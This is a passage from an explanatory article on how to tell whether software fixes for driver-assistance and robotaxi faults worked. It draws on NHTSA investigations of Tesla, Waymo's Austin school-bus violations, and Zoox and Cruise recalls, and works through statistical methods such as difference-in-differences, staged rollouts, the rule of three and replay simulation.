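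The problem was real, though. Complaints were already rising before the Post's article, and some patterns in Tesla's own data matched its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Unexpected braking has probably become less common since then. If it were still as frequent as in early 2022, the owners of up to 695,000 cars would presumably have filed more than 19 complaints in 2025. But the complaint counts don't show how much less common it has become, or whether the updates of February and March 2022 were the reason. By 2024 the same cars had received other software that could have affected braking, including the Autopilot recall update.

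NHTSA may have had better evidence than it published. In May 2022 it asked Tesla for the software version at each incident and the total miles each car had driven with the system on, but a single total per car can't be divided into miles before and after an update. When NHTSA requested newer data in *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), it didn't ask for the miles with the system on. The closing summary contains no rate per mile. It includes a count of 25,731 reports made to Tesla, about 22 times as many as owners made to NHTSA, but not their dates.

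The agency closed the case because of "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) gave the same reason. The agency added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists. Closing it was reasonable after four years of reports without a collision. But the agency based its decision on how dangerous the fault was, and could have reached the same decision even if the updates had done nothing.

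### Six updates to Smart Summon

In April 2026, after six updates, NHTSA closed another Tesla investigation. It concerned Actually Smart Summon, which lets someone standing outside the car use a phone app to make it drive across a car park. The agency knew of 16 crashes when it opened the case, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which also covers crashes with an older version of the feature. By the time it closed the case, it had counted 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, among millions of sessions. Nobody was hurt, and almost all the crashes caused only minor damage.

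NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2026), says the agency closed its Tesla Smart Summon investigation "due to low incident occurrence and low incident severity". Shepardson and Sriram's *US Ends Probe into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* gave the same reason. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had found that the updates "adequately addressed the issues", but the summary contains no such finding. NHTSA described the purpose of each of the six updates and confirmed that owners had received them all. It did not publish a crash rate from before or after any of them.

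Most of the updates also dealt with a small part of the problem. Four of the six helped the car detect when snow or condensation was blocking its cameras, but NHTSA linked only two of the 97 crashes to blocked cameras. Even if those four updates had existed from the start and worked perfectly, there would have been 95 crashes. The cars mostly hit parking gates, neighbouring parked cars and short bollards, often early in a session, when the person with the phone could not see all the way round the car. The other two updates improved how the car detected gates and other objects. They could have prevented many more crashes, but no public data show whether they did.

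In its *Information Request ID PE24033-01* (2025), NHTSA asked for the right figures: the number of sessions by week from September 2024, the software version at each crash, and the expected and actual reduction in the crash rate from each update. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked the agency to keep the number and duration of sessions secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use the data and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. NHTSA may therefore have seen evidence that the updates worked, but people outside the agency and Tesla can't check.

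### Confounders and the direction of their bias

Makers tend to release a fix after a cluster of incidents, and a cluster is often partly bad luck. When luck returns to normal, the number of incidents falls even if the fix has no effect. This is called regression to the mean, and it makes a fix look better than it is.

Suppose a company runs delivery robots in 50 cities, and each city averages four incidents a month. By chance alone, about one of the 50 will have nine or more incidents in any given month. If the company sends new software to that city, the city will probably have about four incidents the next month even if the software has no effect, and the update will appear to have more than halved them.

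Speed cameras are a well-studied example. Authorities tend to install them after a spate of accidents, as the statistics website Understanding Uncertainty explains, so accidents would often have fallen without them. The RAC Foundation's *Cameras save lives* (2010) cites two British studies which agreed that regression to the mean typically accounts for a fall of about 25% in the number of people killed or seriously injured each year, compared with the years used to choose the sites. The cameras still seem to work. The RAC Foundation's *Speed camera data* (2019) describes a later analysis of 551 cameras that allowed for regression to the mean and a general decline in collisions, and found an average fall of 14% in injury collisions nearby.

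Leaving the period that prompted the fix out of the "before" figures is a simple precaution that works for speed cameras but can fail badly for software. A faulty software release contributed to the cluster of incidents before Waymo's school-bus recall, so the cluster was not just bad luck. Leaving it out would exclude most of the behaviour that the update was supposed to stop.

**Publicity** can change how many incidents owners report. If news coverage peaks before the fix and then fades, the fix looks better than it is. News of the recall itself may also prompt owners to report more incidents afterward, including old ones, which makes the fix look worse. Both probably happened with phantom braking.

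**Owners who stop complaining.** An owner whose car brakes unexpectedly every month may complain to NHTSA only once. Complaints then fall as fewer owners are left who haven't yet complained, even if the cars are no better, which makes a fix look more effective than it is.

The cars' own records don't depend on whether owners keep filing complaints. NHTSA's 2024 letter mentions 148 video clips from a Tesla investigation that turned out to show false slowdowns. If Tesla reviewed random samples of braking events from before and after the updates, without telling the reviewers which were which, the results would be much more informative than the complaints.

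Incidents can fall because some people respond to a fault by turning the feature off. Marlin Myers, a Model Y owner in Pennsylvania, told the Post that he had stopped using cruise control on his monthly drives to Philadelphia after the car braked unexpectedly about eight times. A driver like Myers has no more incidents to report, which makes the fix look better.

Dividing incidents by miles driven with the system on removes only part of this bias. If the drivers who stopped using it were the ones whose usual roads set off the fault most often, the remaining miles come from drivers who had less trouble to begin with, so the rate per mile falls too. Conversely, if drivers hear about a fix and start using the system again, incidents may rise even though each mile has become safer.

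The remaining confounders are easier to describe:

| What changes | Example | How the fix looks |
|---|---|---|
| Other updates | Tesla's Autopilot recall update reached the phantom-braking cars from December 2023 | Better if the other update helped, worse if it did harm |
| Season | Tesla released its four camera-blockage updates for Smart Summon in January | Better for a winter fault fixed in winter, worse for one fixed in summer |
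| Roads | In about a third of phantom-braking complaints, the car was on a two-lane road or highway, for example with an oncoming truck in the distance | Better if driving shifts away from the roads that set off the fault, worse if it shifts towards them |
| Fleet growth | PE22002 covered an estimated 416,000 cars when it opened and 695,000 when it closed | Worse, if the analyst compares raw counts |

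A maker can avoid mixing the fix's effect with that of other changes by releasing the fix on its own. Britain's speed-camera programme did something similar, though not for research. According to Allsop (2010), a review of the programme for the RAC Foundation, a road could get a camera only if there was no other obvious way to make it safer. Researchers therefore did not have to separate the camera's effect from that of, say, a new junction built the same year.

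### Separating the fix from everything else

Road-safety researchers have long worked on this problem, because a new road sign raises the same difficulty as a software update. Srinivasan, Gross and Bahar (2016), in *Reliability of Safety Management Methods*, a guide for the US Federal Highway Administration, distinguish experiments from observational studies. Researchers running an experiment choose at random which places get the change, whereas those running an observational study have to use places that somebody else has already chosen, often because they had many crashes. Most road-safety studies are observational. The weakest design compares crashes before and after the change, and all the confounders above can affect it.

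In an **interrupted time series**, the analyst collects weekly incident rates for a long period before the update, ideally more than a year so that every season is included. The analyst fits a trend and a seasonal pattern to those rates, projects them forward as if there had been no update, and compares the projection with the actual rates afterward. A sudden drop just as the cars get the software is evidence that the update helped, but a slow decline that had started months earlier is not.

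This design needs only the updated products, which is useful when a maker has already updated everything. But it can't separate the fix's effect from the effects of anything else that happened at the same time, and its estimate can be badly wrong if the trend before the update was unusual. Complaints about phantom braking were rising steeply when Tesla released its first update. Projecting that rise through the summer of 2022 would have made the updates seem to prevent thousands of complaints, when much of the difference was due to declining news coverage.

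A **difference-in-differences** design adds a comparison group, which NHTSA's 2017 study of Autosteer lacked. The analyst measures how much incidents changed among the updated products and among similar products without the update over the same period. The difference between the two changes is the estimated effect of the update.

Suppose a maker has sent some of its cars an update to stop unexpected braking, while others are still waiting. The cars' own logs record every event and the miles driven with the system on:

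| | Events before | Miles before | Events per 100,000 miles before | Events after | Miles after | Events per 100,000 miles after | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated cars | 500 | 10 million | 5.0 | 240 | 8 million | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| Cars still waiting | 480 | 12 million | 4.0 | 384 | 12 million | 3.2 | 0.80 |

The number of unexpected braking events in the updated cars fell by 52%, partly because drivers used the system less. The rate per mile fell by 40%. The rate also fell by 20% in cars still waiting for the update, perhaps because the weather changed. If the updated cars would have improved by the same proportion anyway, their rate would have fallen from 5.0 to 4.0. It fell to 3.0, so the update seems to have reduced unexpected braking by 25%.

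(The name comes from a version that subtracts instead of dividing. The waiting cars improved by 0.8 events per 100,000 miles, so the updated cars would have reached 4.2 on their own, and the estimated reduction is 29%. The analyst should choose between the two versions before seeing the results.)

The comparison assumes that the two groups' rates would have changed in the same way without the update, though they can start at different levels. An analyst can test this on earlier data by pretending the update came out six months sooner and repeating the calculation. If the imaginary update also seems to work, the groups' rates were already diverging before the real one.

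The maker can bias the comparison by updating the cars with the most incidents first. Some of those cars had just been unlucky, so their incident rate would fall further than the other group's even without the update. If drivers still waiting for the update hear about the fault and watch the road more carefully, they will have fewer crashes, and the update will look less effective than it is.

In its 2024 letter on phantom braking, NHTSA asked Tesla about "peer vehicles", meaning Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Data on these cars might show whether owners of newer cars had the same trouble, but the cars are a poor comparison group for judging the 2022 updates because they weren't on the road before the updates and presumably came with later software.

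The analyst can also check whether an unrelated type of incident, which the update could not have affected, became less common. For example, if complaints about door handles on the same Teslas also fell by 90%, the likely explanation is that owners complain less in general as their cars age. That explanation becomes less plausible if door-handle complaints stayed level.

The check proves little unless the same confounder also affects the unrelated incidents. A drop in door-handle complaints could show that owners had lost interest in reporting problems, but not that news stories about braking had faded, because those stories would not have prompted complaints about door handles.

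Road-safety researchers use the **empirical Bayes method** mainly to correct for regression to the mean. The method combines the number of incidents before the change with the number that is normal for similar places. The steps below apply it to a city where the robots had nine incidents in the month before an update and five in the month after.

1. Use data from many similar cities to predict how many incidents a city like this one should have. Call the prediction P, and suppose it is 4.
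2. Estimate how much similar cities really differ from one another, apart from luck. This is a number k, which is zero if they don't differ at all. Suppose it is 0.25.
3. Calculate the weight for the prediction, w = 1 / (1 + kP). Here it is 1 / (1 + 0.25 × 4), or 0.5.
4. Combine the prediction with the observed number, O: expected incidents = wP + (1 − w)O. Here this is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 9, or 6.5.
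5. Compare the number of incidents after the update with 6.5 instead of 9.

The simple comparison, from nine incidents to five, gives a fall of 44%, while the corrected one, from 6.5 to five, gives 23%. If the cities differed only by luck, k would be zero and the expected number would be four, so five incidents would be a slight increase.

The method needs data from many similar places or products to estimate what is normal. A robotaxi company that operates in a dozen cities might have barely enough, and the correction helps little with a fault that appears in the whole fleet at once. It also doesn't remove the effects of publicity or other updates.

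**Staged rollout.** The cars still waiting for an update make a much better comparison group if the maker chooses the order at random:

1. The maker lists all the cars that need the update and assigns each one at random to a wave, for example one of four.
2. The first wave gets the update in week one, the second in week two, and so on.
3. Each week, the analyst compares the incident rate in the waves that have the update with the rate in those that don't.
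4. The analyst combines the weekly results once every car has the update.

Releasing the fix in random order deals with most of the confounders together. Both groups drive through the same weather, read the same news and receive the same other updates. If the fix followed a run of bad luck, incidents will fall back equally in both groups. The analyst should compare cars by the wave the maker assigned them to, even if some owners installed the fix late, because owners who install updates promptly may also drive differently.

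Randomising individual cars can still give a misleading result. Waymo's cars share remote workers, so if an update made cars ask for help more often, the workers might take longer to answer the cars that didn't have the update. The update would then look better than it is because it had made the other group worse. A company could reduce this problem by randomising whole cities, or by giving each group its own remote workers.

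### Is it ethical to make some people wait?

One objection to releasing a fix in waves is that a maker that believes the fix improves safety should not withhold it from anyone for the sake of a study. Good data would not comfort the parents of a child hit by a car that was still waiting for the update.

This is a strong argument against delaying a fix, but not against randomising the order in which cars receive it. Makers stage their rollouts anyway, as Waymo did with its school-bus update and Tesla with its Autopilot update. Some cars have to be last, and choosing them by lot doesn't make more people wait or make the wait longer. Staging can also protect people, because the maker can stop if the first wave does worse.

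If some cars need a fix more urgently, the maker can update those first and randomise the order within that group rather than across all cars. When Tesla released its updates for cameras blocked by snow, for example, it would have made sense to send them to snowy states like Minnesota before Florida, in random order within the snowy states. This would have lost very little information, since cars in Florida would have had almost no snow-related crashes to compare.

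Slowing a rollout just to lengthen the comparison is harder to justify. Analysts will often want more time, because a few days may produce too few incidents to learn anything. For phantom braking, where four years of reports included no collision, a two-month rollout would have been easy to defend and might have answered the question the investigation left open. For cars that drive past stopped school buses, the maker should update the fleet as fast as it safely can. If it wants a longer comparison, it should keep the cars still waiting for the update away from school routes when children are travelling. But those cars would then meet very few school buses, so the comparison would lose most of its value.

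## How many incidents does it take to tell whether a fix worked?

To show that a fix has halved the incident rate, an analyst typically needs about 48 incidents from before the fix and 24 from an equal amount of use afterwards. In Austin, school bus cameras recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo's cars before the November 2025 update was complete, and five in the next eight weeks. Those numbers are too small to tell whether the update helped, but they show that it did not come close to ending the violations.

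### How much counts vary by luck

If incidents are rare and independent, the number in a given period follows the Poisson distribution. If the average number is μ, the probability of exactly k incidents is e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. Suppose a fleet averages ten incidents a month and nothing about it changes. By this formula, it will have six or fewer in about 13% of months. A useless update released just before such a month would appear to have reduced incidents by at least 40%.

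The typical size of this random variation, called the standard deviation, is the square root of the average count. For an average of ten incidents, it is about three, or nearly a third of the average. For an average of 1,000, it is about 32, or roughly 3%. Large counts are therefore much more informative than small ones.

An analyst who wants the rate ratio, R, has two uncertain counts to deal with, because luck affects the number of incidents before the fix as well as the number after it. The usual solution is to take the total as given and ask how it divides. Call the exposure before the fix t₁ and the exposure after it t₂. If the original rate was λ, the expected numbers are λt₁ before and Rλt₂ after, so each incident falls in the later period with probability

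p = Rt₂ / (t₁ + Rt₂)

The original rate, which nobody knows exactly, has cancelled out. Given the total number of incidents, the number after the fix follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in that many tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. If the fix did nothing, R is 1 and p is the later period's share of the exposure.

For example, suppose a system has eight incidents before a fix and two in an equal period afterwards, a 75% drop. If the fix did nothing, each of the ten incidents was equally likely to fall in either period, like a fair coin toss. A useless fix would therefore produce a result at least this good 5.5% of the time, the chance of getting two heads or fewer in ten tosses.

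### The Austin violations

Austin is a good place to try this because the school district's method of detecting violations stayed much the same. Ekbatani reported that the district installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024.

The district recorded the first 19 violations between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo finished installing the update on November 17. It received its 20th citation on December 1, Community Impact reported, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the next four violations to December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12. (December 13 was a Saturday, so that date may be wrong, but the count is the same.)

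School days are a rough measure of exposure. Austin ISD's 2025–26 calendar had 58 school days up to November 17 and 24 from then to January 12. The rate of violations was 0.33 per school day before the update was complete and 0.21 afterward, a fall of 36% (a rate ratio of 0.64).

The later period contains 24 of the 82 school days, or 29%. If the update did nothing, about seven of the 24 violations should have happened in that period, and there would be a 25% chance of a result at least as good as the one observed, meaning five or fewer violations.

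Repeating the calculation for other values of R gives a range for the true effect. If R were 0.19, there would be only a 2.5% chance of five or more later violations. If R were 1.76, there would be only a 2.5% chance of five or fewer. The values between these limits form the 95% interval, so the Austin data are compatible with anything from a fall of about four-fifths to a rise of about three-quarters, including no change.

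The result also depends on what is counted. Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), dates five of the first 19 violations to the rollout, so an analyst could reasonably leave that period out. The NTSB lists another violation on January 14. An opinion column in School Transportation News, *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, gives a total of 25 up to about February 10, which would mean nearly four weeks passed without another violation.

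| Choice | Before | After | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 19 in 58 days | 5 in 24 days | 0.64 | 0.19 to 1.76 |
| Add January 14 | 19 in 58 days | 6 in 26 days | 0.70 | 0.23 to 1.83 |
| Leave out the rollout | 14 in 49 days | 5 in 24 days | 0.73 | 0.21 to 2.14 |
| Continue to February 10 | 19 in 58 days | 6 in 44 days | 0.42 | 0.14 to 1.08 |
| Assume 40% more driving per school day after the update | 19 in 58 days | 5 in the equivalent of 33.6 days | 0.45 | 0.13 to 1.26 |

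Every interval includes 1, which means no change, although the one that runs to February only just does.

The last row allows for growth in the fleet. Waymo's cars had driven 96 million miles by June 2025 (EVMagz), 127 million by September (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025) and 170.7 million by December (Waymo). They therefore drove about 41% more miles in the last quarter of the year than in the one before.

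Austin may not have shared in that growth. Axios' *Waymo expands Austin service area* (2025) reported more than 100 Waymo cars there in July 2025, and School Transportation News still reported just over 100 in early 2026. The main calculation can rule out no change only if driving per school day rose by more than 76%. Waymo could settle this part of the question by publishing its weekly mileage in Austin during school-run hours.

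Another difficulty is that most cars presumably ran an older version, without the fault, for the first four weeks of school. Excluding those weeks would require the date of each violation and would make the "before" count even smaller.

The intervals are probably too narrow as well, because the Poisson distribution assumes that one incident doesn't make another more likely. An Austin police official told FOX 7 that about 98% of people cited for passing a bus in the first semester did not get a second citation. But Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so if the software mishandles the layout of one bus stop, several cars may fail there in the same month. Incidents that cluster like this provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

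### What zero incidents can prove

If the average number of incidents is μ, the probability of seeing none is e^(−μ). This is 5% when μ is about 3, so a higher average would produce zero incidents less than 5% of the time. After n units of exposure without an incident, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

By this rule, a delivery robot that stops at all twenty crossings on a test course could still be failing at up to 15% of crossings. To conclude that it fails less than once in 2,000 crossings, the company would have to watch it stop correctly at 6,000 in a row.

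We can apply the rule to Waymo's statement, quoted by Bot Mutiny, that it has "received no citations since March". There are about 90 school days from April 1 to November 6, 2026, using Austin ISD's revised 2026–27 calendar for the autumn. If no car passed an Austin bus in that time, the true rate there is probably no higher than 3/90, or one violation every 30 school days, compared with one every three school days before the update. Allowing for uncertainty in the earlier figure, the rate has fallen to at most about 11% of what it was.

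For Austin, this is much better evidence than the comparison that ends in January. But it assumes that the district kept recording violations and Waymo kept driving at school times, and it reflects all of Waymo's changes, not just the November update.

Zero-incident claims are also weak because the person making the claim can choose the starting date, and any company can truthfully report no incidents since its last one. To guard against this, one can check how likely so long a gap would have been at the old rate. At 0.33 violations per school day, Austin should have had about 30 in 90 school days, so luck cannot explain zero. A company that averages one incident a year would often go six months without one even if nothing had changed, so six months without an incident is almost no evidence that its fix worked.

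### How many incidents are enough?

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real effect of a given size. Analysts commonly aim for 80% power and accept at most a 5% chance (2.5% in each direction) of finding an effect that isn't there.

Suppose a fix halves the incident rate, exposure is the same before and after, and the two periods contain N incidents in total. If the fix had done nothing, the later period would contain N/2 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5√N. By chance, a count falls more than 1.96 standard deviations below its average only 2.5% of the time, so the analyst concludes that the fix worked if the later count is below N/2 − 0.98√N.

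Because the fix actually halves the rate, the later period contains N/3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.47√N. About 80% of the time the count will be no more than 0.84 standard deviations above that average, or N/3 + 0.40√N. For 80% power, this has to be at or below the analyst's threshold:

N/3 + 0.40√N ≤ N/2 − 0.98√N

This simplifies to √N ≥ 8.3, so N has to be about 68. The exact binomial test needs about 72, because incidents come in whole numbers.

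| True effect of the fix | Incidents needed before | Incidents expected after |
|---|---|---|
| Rate falls by 25% | About 220 | About 165 |
| Rate falls by 50% | 48 | 24 |
| Rate falls by 75% | 16 | 4 |

At the original rate, Austin would have taken about 147 school days, most of a school year, to record 48 violations. With the data available in mid-January, the test had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a halving of the violation rate. A statistician could have predicted, before seeing the later violations, that the comparison would probably be inconclusive.

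When a maker fixes a fault quickly, there are also few incidents from before the fix to compare with. Waymo's engineers identified the school-bus fault in October, within weeks of the faulty software's wide release, and nobody would have wanted them to wait for 48 violations before fixing it.

### Why deaths cannot settle the question

Illegal passes of school buses rarely kill a child. FOX 7, citing NHTSA, reports that other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023. School Transportation News cites an estimate of 43.5 million illegal passes a year in the United States, which school transport officials extrapolated from a one-day count by bus drivers. These figures imply roughly one death for every 12 million illegal passes. Even if an illegal pass by a driverless car were a thousand times as dangerous, a fleet making 50 of them a year would kill a child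 about once in 240 years.

Deaths from all causes also accumulate too slowly to show whether a fix worked. Suppose a robotaxi fleet kills one person every 100 million miles and its maker releases an update that halves the rate. The fleet would have to drive 4.8 billion miles before the update to record 48 deaths, and another 4.8 billion after it to confirm the improvement. At Waymo's pace in late 2025, the first 4.8 billion would take 27 years. NHTSA's review of Autopilot, which covered a far larger fleet, included 13 relevant fatal crashes.

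The alternative is to count something more frequent that tends to come before harm, such as a near miss or a broken traffic rule. Illegal passes are one such substitute, and counting them in Austin made it possible to discuss whether the update worked. But a substitute is useful only if reducing it also reduces injuries.

Suppose a fleet illegally passes 100 buses in a term. In 90 cases the car stops and then creeps past, and in ten it never recognises the bus and passes at full speed. An update prevents 80 of the slow passes and none of the fast ones, so violations fall by 80%. But if a fast pass is 50 times as dangerous as a slow one, total danger falls by only 14%. This could plausibly have happened in Austin. The fault Waymo repaired affected cars that had slowed or stopped, but the district's transport director told Ekbatani that some cars did not stop at all.

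Researchers can test whether near misses predict injuries by checking whether the cities, roads and software versions with more near misses per mile also have more injuries per mile. A more direct test is whether earlier fixes that reduced near misses also reduced injuries. Both tests require records of many injuries, which will usually have to come from several companies or from human drivers. In the meantime, an analyst can weight each violation by the car's speed and its distance from the nearest pedestrian. The analyst should choose the weights before seeing which software version scores better.

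### Starting from a stated belief

Small incident counts are more useful to someone who already has other evidence, such as tests of the new software. Bayesian updating combines the two. Before seeing the incidents, the analyst assigns a probability, called the prior, to each possible effect of the fix. The analyst then multiplies each prior by the probability of getting the observed count if the fix had that effect.

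For simplicity, suppose that the Austin update either had no effect, halved the rate of violations, or cut it by 90%. The probability that exactly five of the 24 violations would come in the later period is 12.7% if it had no effect, 17.7% if it halved the rate, and 0.2% if it cut the rate by 90%. The table applies these figures to two people, one with no opinion about the update and one who was confident in it:

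| Effect of the update | No opinion: before | No opinion: after | Confident: before | Confident: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 42% | 5% | 18% |
| Halved the rate | 33% | 58% | 15% | 77% |
| Cut the rate by 90% | 33% | Under 1% | 80% | 5% |

The two still disagree about whether the update helped. But after five violations, both think it very unlikely that the update nearly solved the problem, even though one of them began 80% sure that it had.

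A maker can pick a prior that favours its own product, but this is harder to do unnoticed if it has to publish the prior with its recall report, before the results exist. Others can then repeat the calculation with their own priors. A predicted reduction in crashes of the kind NHTSA asked Tesla about, with a range attached, would provide most of the information needed for a prior.

### Looking at the data more than once

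Regulators and makers want to check the numbers every week, but the ordinary significance test is designed for a single check. An analyst who applies it after each of ten equal batches of data, and stops at the first significant result, will wrongly conclude that a useless fix had an effect about 19% of the time instead of 5%. In the Austin data, the result was far from significant in mid-January and close to significant by February 10. Someone who wanted to credit the update could have been tempted to keep extending the period until the interval excluded 1.

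Sequential tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, let a team check the data repeatedly as incidents accumulate. They work especially well in a staged rollout. Suppose half the cars, chosen at random, have the fix, and both halves drive the same amount. The chance that the next incident involves an updated car is one in two if the fix does nothing and one in three if it halves the incident rate.

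The analyst starts with a score of 1, then multiplies it by 4/3 after each incident in a car without the fix and by 2/3 after each incident in a car with it. If the score reaches 20, the analyst concludes that the fix works, and the maker updates the remaining cars.

If the fix has no effect, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, no matter how often the analyst looks. If the fix halves the rate, the score takes about 55 incidents on average to reach 20, compared with 72 for the test with a single look. If the fix works perfectly, the score takes only 11 incidents, all in cars without the fix.

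To detect a fix that makes things worse, the analyst can run a second score with the multipliers swapped. This score can reasonably stop at a lower number, perhaps 5. That raises the risk of a false alarm to as much as 20%, but a false alarm only means pausing the rollout.

None of this helps when a comparison has too few incidents. Waymo installed its update over 12 days, and Austin recorded five violations in that time. Even if half the fleet had been updated throughout those 12 days and all five violations had involved cars still waiting for the update, the score would have reached only 4.2.

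### Who bears the cost of a wrong answer?

The Austin data show no significant change, which means that luck could easily explain the difference. They don't show that the fix did nothing. They also don't establish Waymo's claim to FOX 7 of "material improvement in our performance since our software update", although that claim may well be true.

A regulator that wrongly accepts that a fix worked endangers the people near the product, in this case children getting off buses. If it wrongly concludes that the fix failed, it mostly harms the maker, through another recall or a restriction on its service, though passengers may also lose rides.

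When there are few incidents, whoever has the burden of proof will usually fail to meet it. By mid-January, Waymo could not have shown that its update had reduced violations in Austin, and NHTSA could not have shown that the update had done nothing. Assigning the burden therefore decides many cases before anyone collects data. For a fault that could kill a child, the burden should fall on the maker, which has the exposure data.

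A maker can make its claim easier and fairer to test by saying in advance how large an improvement it expects. In November 2025 Waymo told the district that it had fixed the issue, according to a district spokesperson quoted by Community Impact. If "fixed" meant that violations would fall by at least 90%, there was only about a 0.2% chance that five or more of the 24 violations would come after the update, so the claim was almost certainly wrong. If it meant that violations would fall by half, the evidence available in January could not rule that out.

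## Can tests and simulation replace waiting for road data?

Tests can show within days that new software behaves differently in the situation that caused a crash, but they can't show how often the cars will fail on real roads. They come closest to replacing road data when a few known conditions produce the fault every time. For very rare faults, they may be the only evidence a maker can get before it puts its cars back on the road.

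### Replaying a crash

In April 2025, an empty robotaxi operated by Zoox hit a car in Las Vegas. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), when the robotaxi was traveling above 40 mph, its software could predict with unwarranted confidence that a car creeping out of a driveway would keep going. If the other car stopped instead, the robotaxi might be unable to avoid it.

Zoox tested its fix in simulation but did not describe its method. A common one is replay simulation, which means running new software on a recorded incident to see what it would have done. For a crash like this one, it could work as follows:

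1. Engineers collect what the car recorded: the data from its cameras and other sensors, its speed and position, and the map it was using.
2. They run the old software on the recording. It should make the same mistake. If it doesn't, the replay is missing something important, and a good result from the new software would mean little.
3. They run the new software on the same recording, starting a few seconds before the mistake, and compare its predictions and its steering and braking commands with the old ones.
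4. They find the moment when the new commands would have put the car somewhere else. After that, the recording no longer shows what would have happened.
5. They continue with a simulation in which models of the other road users react to what the car now does.
6. They repeat the simulated part many times with different reactions, because nobody knows how the real driver would have reacted.

The recording can stop being valid quickly. Suppose the old software held a steady 45 mph and the new software brakes moderately, at 4 metres per second squared. The car is 2 metres behind its recorded position after one second and 8 metres behind after two, so its cameras would have seen the driveway from a different place. In the recording the other driver stopped, perhaps because a robotaxi was coming at 45 mph. If the robotaxi had slowed down, that driver might have pulled out. An engineer who let the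 recording run to the end would see the other car stop every time, and might wrongly conclude that braking had made the situation safe.

Traffic behind the robotaxi can cause the opposite error. A recorded car keeps its recorded speed whatever happens in front of it, so it may hit a simulated robotaxi that brakes early, although a real driver would have slowed down. If the engineers replace the recorded car with a model driver that always brakes in time, they will miss real rear-end collisions. This matters because NHTSA found that unnecessary hard braking by Zoox's cars had contributed to four collisions.

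### Variations, closed courses and regression suites

A crash will never happen again in exactly the same way, so engineers also vary its details. Seven robotaxi speeds, five speeds for the creeping car, six stopping points and four kinds of light make 840 versions of the driveway crash. The engineers should hold out some of these as a test and not look at them until the fix is finished. Otherwise they may adjust the software until it passes the versions they have seen, without solving the general problem.

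Simulation can also show where a fault does not occur. Two days after the Las Vegas crash, Zoox concluded from simulation and analysis that the fault appeared only above 40 mph. It resumed driverless service in lower-speed areas and kept its cars off the faster Las Vegas routes until it had a fix.

A simulator can contain the same mistaken assumptions as the software it tests. If the engineers never thought of a person lying on the ground, that situation may be missing from both the training examples and the simulated streets. A closed course, where the company drives real cars through staged situations, at least tests the real sensors and brakes. But each run takes minutes rather than seconds, and the people driving the other cars know what is going to happen.

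Another of Zoox's faults seems well suited to testing on a closed course. In May 2025 an e-scooter rider in San Francisco hit a stopped robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the software could lose track of a person lying at certain spots next to the car when the car was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second. A tester could put a dummy at each of those spots and check whether the car stayed still.

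The engineers also need to check what else the fix changed. They can do this with a regression suite, a stored set of situations that every new version has to handle. For the driveway fix, the suite should include parked cars that the robotaxi ought to pass without braking.

After the Las Vegas crash, Zoox began testing its fix on April 11, in simulation and on test cars with drivers. It cleared the fix through its internal safety process on April 15, and every car on public roads had it by April 17. Zoox released the San Francisco fix 13 days after the crash there. It did not report how many tests it ran, what counted as a pass or how the software scored, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the tests were. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, about a July 2026 update, Zoox said it would keep monitoring performance on the road, which is the right approach even after good tests.

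### Cruise and the pedestrian

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company. The robotaxi braked but hit the pedestrian too. It stopped, but its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, so it tried to pull over and dragged the person forward. Cruise said in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 vehicles, that the car "would have remained stationary" with the new software.

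Replay is good at testing a claim like this because the software made its mistake while interpreting data the car had already recorded, so engineers could give the new software the same data. The recording would stop being valid only once the updated car stayed still instead of pulling over, and by then the software would have made the decision being tested.

Cruise did not say how it reached this conclusion, though. It described about three weeks of simulation and review of old driving data, but that work was meant to find out when the fault could recur. It said it had installed the new software on its supervised test fleet but gave no results.

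The claim also covers only one incident, so it would be true even if the fix worked only for that exact collision. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, about an earlier problem, had gone further and said the issue "would not recur", which replaying a single crash could not establish. For the 2023 pedestrian fix, Cruise also needed to check that its cars would still pull out of traffic after collisions where that was safer.

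Cruise could not have waited for road data. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, it would have needed 30 million to 300 million miles without a recurrence to show that the new rate was lower. The upper figure is about six times the distance Waymo's fleet had driven without a human driver by the end of 2024.

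NHTSA never had to decide whether the update worked. When it closed its investigation in January 2025, it repeated Cruise's statement, described the recall as "intended to address" the defect, and noted that Cruise had ceased operating. It reported no test of its own. NHTSA had opened the investigation to find out whether the cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, but the recall dealt only with what they did after a collision. To assess their caution, it reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five of these were collisions, and the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian in each.

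### A towed truck, a pole and some gates

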